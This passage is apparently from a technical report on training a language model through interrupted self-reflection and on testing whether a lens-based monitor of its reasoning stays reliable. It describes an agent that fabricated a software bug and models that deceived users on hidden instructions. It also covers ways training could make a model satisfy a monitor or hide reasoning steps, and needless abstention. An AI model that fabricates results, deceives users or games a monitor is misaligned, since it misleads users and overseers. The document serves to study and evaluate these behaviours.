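*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, a method Anthropic has tried that changes a model's behaviour without rewarding either the behaviour or the activations. The idea follows from what the J-lens measures. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for words it might say, then training what it would say if interrupted should also change how it reasons without interruption.

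The researchers took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments. They let Claude Haiku 4.5 work on each task, stopped it at a random point and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good reply, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution and had it apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then deleted the principles and trained the model to give the same reply without them. They trained it only on the reply, not on the work before it.

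The new model took the tests without being interrupted or asked to reflect. In the first test, it was given 27 long records in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and created one by editing the code. The model had to write a short progress report on each. Another model graded the reports from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for explicitly presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, mostly because the model now admitted the fabrication outright instead of leaving it for a careful reader to notice.

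The second test used 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to bring in higher fees. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. The model now usually refused the instruction and told the user about it.

After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens readout before the model had written anything. To test whether these mattered, the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words from the activations. The trained model's score on the progress reports went back up from 0.07 to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. Most of the improvement depended on those directions.

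On the role-plays, where a lower score means more honesty, removing 63 words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. The trained model was still much more honest than the original with those words removed, so most of its improvement must have come from something else.

This training doesn't use any detector's output, so the model can't earn a higher score by changing its activations. But the method is designed to change what the J-lens reads, and developers who use the lens as a monitor need to account for that.

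### A sketch for missing steps

Nobody has published a test of this method on missing steps, so it is still a proposal. It aims to make a model inclined to say "I have not worked out this step" whenever that is true, in the hope that it will then become more careful without being asked.

The developer would start with questions that have labelled intermediate steps, and record which steps the lens detects in the original model. The developer would then give the model each question again and interrupt it before it answers, with a prompt such as "Is there anything you need for this answer that you haven't worked out?" If a step was missing, the training reply would be "I have not worked out the year she was born, so I should do that before naming a country." If no step was missing, it would be "No, I have what I need." As in Anthropic's experiment, the developer would train the model only on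 these replies.

The labels would need to be more accurate than a single lens can provide. In the earlier illustration with a threshold of rank 25, a third of the alarms were false, so a third of the replies admitting a missing step would be untrue. Suppose a second method also catches 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, and its mistakes are independent of the lens's. If the developer kept only the cases that both methods flagged, about 81 shortcuts and 2 false alarms would remain, and under 3% of the admissions would be untrue. Real methods would probably share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

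For each kind of question, the step should also be missing in half the examples and present in the other half. Otherwise, as in outcome training, the model could learn to give the admission for every question with a hidden year and the reassurance for every question with a hidden country. Balanced examples would force it to use more specific information, if it has access to any. Claude's mistaken account of its own addition suggests that it may not.

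Here the proposal also requires more than Anthropic's experiment did. A reminder to be honest is appropriate in almost any task, so the model could improve by becoming more honest everywhere. But "I have not worked out this step" is true of only some answers. If the model learned it as a general attitude, it would hedge on memorised facts and give up right answers needlessly. When it is not interrupted, the model should check, warn or decline more often on answers with a missing step than on equally confident answers where the step is present.

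The replies should name the kind of step and leave out its value. Training on "I have not worked out that she was born in 1988" would make the model more disposed to say "1988" at that point, which is what the J-lens measures. The lens might then list the year before every answer, including those the model reached by a shortcut. Even "the year she was born" could bring "year" and "born" into the readout, so the developer should count only the value itself as evidence of the step. The developer should also set the monitor's threshold again after training.

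## How to test whether the behaviour is right and the signal intact

After training a model to admit when it hasn't worked out a step, a developer needs to check whether it now abstains on the right questions and whether the lens is still accurate. One check can pass while the other fails. The model may abstain on the right questions for reasons unrelated to the step, or the lens may find every step only because training has changed what it reads.

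### The risk-coverage curve

When a system abstains below a threshold, its coverage and selective risk depend on that threshold, and the risk-coverage curve plots both across all thresholds. To draw it, a developer ranks graded answers from most to least reliable, then calculates the error rate for the top answer, the top two, and so on.

The ten invented answers below are sorted by output confidence. The combined probability uses the weights from the earlier example, where a missing step divides the odds of being right by three and a present step doubles them.

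| Answer | Output confidence | Step | Combined probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | Found | 99.5% | Right |
| B | 98% | Missing | 94% | Wrong |
| C | 97% | Found | 98% | Right |
| D | 96% | Missing | 89% | Right |
| E | 90% | Found | 95% | Right |
| F | 85% | Found | 92% | Right |
| G | 75% | Found | 86% | Wrong |
| H | 70% | Found | 82% | Right |
| I | 60% | Found | 75% | Right |
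| J | 50% | Missing | 25% | Wrong |

Ranking by combined probability moves B, the confident error, from second place to fourth. The two curves are:

| Answers shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ranked by confidence | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| Error rate, ranked by combined probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

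The area under the curve, or AURC, reduces each row to one number, and lower is better. With evenly spaced points it is close to the average error rate, which is 25% for the first ranking and 17% for the second. (Abdaljalil and colleagues join the points with straight lines before measuring the area, which gives slightly lower numbers here.)

The AURC falls by a third, but all of the improvement comes from the first three answers, so a developer who wants to show eight answers out of ten gains nothing. Abdaljalil and colleagues therefore also report the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. A developer can also fix the error rate and compare coverage. If at most 10% of the displayed answers may be wrong, ranking by confidence alone allows one answer and the combined ranking allows three. If the limit is 20%, both allow six.

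A test should also count needless abstentions, the right answers that the system withholds. If the system shows six answers, it withholds H and I, two of the seven right ones (29%). A score that penalises errors puts the gains and losses on one scale. With the best cut-off chosen in hindsight, the combined ranking scores 3 points at $c = 4$ and confidence alone scores 1. At $c = 1$ both score 5, so the reading helps only when errors are penalised heavily.

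### What existing benchmarks measure

*AbstentionBench*, a widely used benchmark from researchers at Meta, has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets and covers six reasons to abstain, such as a false premise or an unknown answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but leaves out the dog's weight. The benchmark doesn't test for missing intermediate steps inside the model, so a model would be expected to answer the spider question whether or not "spider" appeared in its activations.

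The Meta researchers tested 20 models in 2025, mainly measuring recall, or how often a model abstained when the question called for it. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions. Larger versions of Llama did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in written reasoning did 24% worse on average than the same models without it. Those models are now old, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different reward can improve abstention.

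Grading errors and artificial questions in such benchmarks both matter when designing a new test. In *AbstentionBench*, a small language model judges whether each reply abstains, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If its mistakes are equally common in both directions, a true difference of 20 percentage points between two models would appear as about 15. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) avoids this problem by teaching its model a fixed "I don't know" that a program can match exactly. *EARS* (2026) points out that questions made unanswerable by editing may not resemble what users really ask.

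Agents, models that carry out tasks and don't only answer questions, have trouble stopping too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests them on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should complete and one that it should decline. The 17 models tested completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined, and none exceeded 60% on the paired score. Pairing is a good way to catch models that always act or always refuse. A test for missing steps can't copy this design directly, because we don't know in advance whether the model should answer or abstain when a step is missing. In the running example, 75% of the answers with a missing step are right.

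### Factual tests that penalise guessing

Current models have improved a lot on tests that subtract points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, with the score

$$100 \times \frac{\text{right} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Abstentions and partly correct answers count only in the denominator, so this is the penalised score with $c = 1$. In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth with 0. GPT-5 got more questions right (39% against 36%) but scored below zero, because it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues call that 81% the hallucination rate.

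By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed a top score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra. In October it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the 3,000 questions that remain, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures for Carbon and Fable imply very different habits:

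| | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score at $c = 1$ | Score at $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 7% | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 46 | −20 |

The error rates exclude partly correct answers. Fable answers more questions correctly, and Carbon is much better at abstaining when it lacks the answer. Their scores are fairly close at $c = 1$, but Carbon's is far higher at $c = 4$. The comparison at $c = 4$ is a little unfair to Fable, because the models were told only that abstaining is better than being wrong. Fable might have been more careful if the prompt had specified that each error would lose four points.

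The hallucination rate is misleading unless accuracy is reported with it. On the earlier question set, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined almost everything it didn't know. Perhaps for this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy and hallucination rate separately in the company's overall index.

None of these scores uses the model's activations, so a model could score very well by recognising obscure topics and still answer confidently on a familiar topic through a shortcut that skips the intermediate step.

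### When the prompt causes the abstention

A rise in abstention after training may have little to do with what the model knows. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models logic problems whose answer was always "True" or "False". When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The same change had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

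The researchers then varied one thing at a time:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" | No significant change |
| Replace it with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean" | Abstention changed by at most 6.2 points |
| Label the options A, B and C | Little change for most models |
| Move the option to another position | Changed by at most 4.1 points |
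| Make the model's choice of words more random | Rose by at most 7.4 points |
| Ask each abstained question three more times | The model abstained all three times on 66% of them, against 8% expected by chance |
| Remove the option and ask again | About 66% right, where guessing gives 50% |

One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. So the models treated any spare option as a way to abstain. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, their replies faulted the question in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had an answer. A separate model read the written reasoning and judged that it had already reached the right answer in about 41% of the abstentions.

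These controls make a good case that the prompt caused much of the abstention, but they don't show that all of it was a mistake. With two options, a model can get 66% right by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. The models got about 79% right over all the problems, so the ones they abstained on were harder. They also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer. Declining the abstained questions as a group would be better than answering them at $c = 4$, where an answer needs an 80% chance of being right, but worse at $c = 1$. Ling and colleagues specified no penalty for wrong answers.

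To test whether a model abstains because a step is missing, the developer should ask each question with an invitation to abstain, without one, and with a meaningless extra option, using the same prompts before and after training. If training raises abstention by the same amount whether the step is missing or found, the model has probably learned to respond to the invitation.

### A matched test set

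The tests below are proposals, except where a named study has run something similar. The main test needs questions with intermediate steps listed in advance. For each question, the developer records the model's answer, its output confidence and the lens's reading. The developer then grades the answers and groups the results by question type and narrow confidence band. Each group should contain both right and wrong answers, some with the step found and some with it missing.

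If the test set has equal numbers of each combination, the developer has to weight the answers back to their natural frequencies. Otherwise, with 40 answers of each kind, half are wrong whether or not the lens found the step, so the reading would look useless however well it predicts errors. In the running example, each of the 40 right answers with the step found would stand for 18 real ones, while each of the 40 wrong answers with the step found would stand for one.

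Even without weights, the balanced set shows what the model responds to. If the model declines 60% of the answers with a missing step and 10% of the others, whether or not the answers are right, it is responding to the missing step. If it declines mostly wrong answers whatever the lens finds, it has learned some other sign of error. That may be just as valuable to users, but it isn't the purpose of the training.

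Filters like those used for SOCRATES remove questions that a model could answer through a shortcut, which makes a right answer better evidence of real reasoning. But the monitor is supposed to catch shortcuts, so the developer should keep the removed questions as a separate test. That test should include pairs such as Johansson and Stone, where the same shortcut gives one right answer and one wrong answer.

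The developer can then use the set to compare four policies. Suppose the AI gives 1,000 confident answers, of which 90% are right, and 1,000 unsure answers, of which 60% are right. In both groups, the intermediate step is missing in 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

| Policy | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld | Score at $c = 2$ | Score at $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
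| Always answer | 100% | 25% | 0% | 500 | −500 |
| Confidence only | 50% | 10% | 40% | 700 | 500 |
| Missing step only | 70% | 14% | 20% | 800 | 400 |
| Both, threshold set for $c = 2$ | 82% | 16% | 8% | 860 | 340 |
| Both, threshold set for $c = 4$ | 38% | 5% | 52% | 640 | 560 |

Using both signals gives the best score in each column, provided the threshold suits the penalty $c$. At $c = 2$, the combined policy withholds only low-confidence answers with a missing step. At $c = 4$, it shows only high-confidence answers where the step was found. A developer should also compare these policies with one that combines a general error probe with output confidence.

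The smaller the difference in error rate between confident answers with the step missing and those with it found, the more answers the test needs. If the error rates are 25% and 5%, the developer needs about 50 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they are 10% and 5%, the developer needs about 430 of each. The test requires answers that the developer hasn't already used to set the lens's threshold or the weights.

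### Whether abstention follows the step

A model that abstains more often when a step is missing may be responding to something else that tends to occur at the same time, such as an unusual name. To check, the developer can change the step inside the model without changing the question. If the model abstains because "spider" is missing, each intervention below should have a different effect.

| Change to the activations | Expected answer | Expected abstention |
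|---|---|---|
| Remove "spider" where the lens found it | Unreliable | Rises |
| Swap "spider" for "ant" | "6" | Stays low |
| Remove an unrelated word that is equally active | "8" | Stays low |
| Add "spider" where it was missing | "8" | Falls |

The swap matters because removing anything important may disrupt the model enough to make it decline. After a swap, the model still represents an animal, so it should give a confident wrong answer. If abstention rises as much after the swap as after the removal, the model is reacting to the disturbance rather than to the missing step.

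Removing "spider" might cause the model to abstain just by making "8" less probable, since models abstain more when their confidence falls, as Kumaran and colleagues showed by steering Gemma. The developer should therefore compare only cases with similar answer probabilities before abstaining. The test also works only on questions where a swap changes the answer, which was true of 54–70% of the two-step questions tried on Claude models.

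Gurnee and colleagues have already run the swaps, but they examined the model's answers rather than whether it abstained. Other work, including *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), looks for the mechanism behind abstention. If that work identifies which part of a model controls whether it declines, a developer could check whether removing "spider" changes the activity there. Such a change may be visible even when the final reply stays the same.

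### Whether the lens still works after training

Before training, the developer should save the lens, the test questions and every reading. Afterwards, they can use three checks to tell better reasoning from a changed signal.

The test that needs the least computing is to fit a fresh lens to the trained model and compare it with the saved one. In Anthropic's experiments, averaging over as few as ten texts gave a usable J-lens. If "spider" shows up with the fresh lens but not the saved one, training has moved the step to a form the saved lens can't read, and the developer can fix this by replacing the lens. New steps that show up only with the saved lens are more worrying, since the model may have learned to satisfy that particular lens.

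A second kind of reader, kept out of training entirely, guards against changes that make every J-lens give false readings. One candidate is the set of average-activation representations that Gurnee and colleagues built without the lens. The developer should use this reader once, on the finished model, and not to choose among models.

The last check is to swap the steps that appeared during training, because neither reader shows whether the model uses the steps that the reader detects. Suppose the lens detected the step in 760 of 1,000 answers before training and in 950 afterwards, and 70% of the original 760 answers change to match a swapped step. If about 70% of the 190 new cases also change, the model has probably learned to work out more steps. If only 10% do, most of the new steps play no part in the answer. The overall rate would then fall only from 70% to 58%, which is easy to dismiss,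 so the developer needs to look at the new cases separately.

Training can also hide a step that the model still uses. The sign would be an answer that changes when the developer swaps the step using the second reader's representations, even though no step is visible. In that case, a monitor would raise an alarm about sound reasoning, and the model would seem less reliable than before.

### Results that count as failure

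Before running the tests, the developer should write down which results would count as failure, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards. How much needless abstention and disagreement between readers is acceptable depends on the use, but the comparisons below apply generally.

| Test | Failing result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four policies on new questions | Adding the missing step doesn't improve on confidence at the intended $c$ | Phillips and colleagues ran a similar comparison with an error probe; proposed for missing steps |
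| Prompt controls | Abstention rises as much when the step is found as when it is missing | Ling and colleagues ran the controls on logic problems; proposed here |
| Removing the step | Abstention rises no more than after removing an unrelated word | Proposed |
| Fresh lens | New steps appear only in the saved lens | Yeung and Ramaswamy refitted a correctness probe after training; proposed for the lens |
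| Reader kept out of training | It finds no increase in steps although the lens does | Proposed |
| Swapping new steps | The answer follows far less often than for the old steps | Gurnee and colleagues ran swaps without this training; proposed as a check on it |

A failure in the first two rows means the behaviour is wrong, even if the lens works. Failing the removal test is less serious if the policy still scores well, because the model may have found another good sign of error. But the developer could no longer say that the model abstains because a step is missing. If either of the last two tests fails, the developer shouldn't use the saved lens as a monitor, however good the model's answers are.

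### What a trial with users must measure

A policy that scores well on graded answers can still fail when people use it. The earlier calculation for warnings used invented figures for how much a warning reduces the value of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. A randomised trial could measure both.

Participants would do a realistic task, such as answering customers' questions or completing a medical form, with one of four versions of the assistant. The first would always answer, the second would add a specific warning when a step is missing, and the third would decline to answer when a step is missing. The fourth would attach equally specific warnings to randomly chosen answers, at the same rate as the second. If random warnings help as much as real ones, the benefit comes from making people more careful, and the developer doesn't need a lens.

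The main outcome should be whether the participant's final answer is right, counted separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The trial also has to record how long each answer takes, whether people check the fact named in a warning, and what they do after a refusal. If the participants are reviewers, it should record their own answers before they see the model's. Ratings of trust or helpfulness can't replace these measurements.

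Answers without a warning need as much attention as those with one. In the running example, 40 of the 100 confident errors have the step present, so the monitor does not flag them. If people take the lack of a warning as approval and stop checking, more of these errors could get through with the monitor than without it, and a trial that followed only flagged answers would miss the increase. The trial should last long enough for people to get used to the warnings, which should be as rare as in real use.
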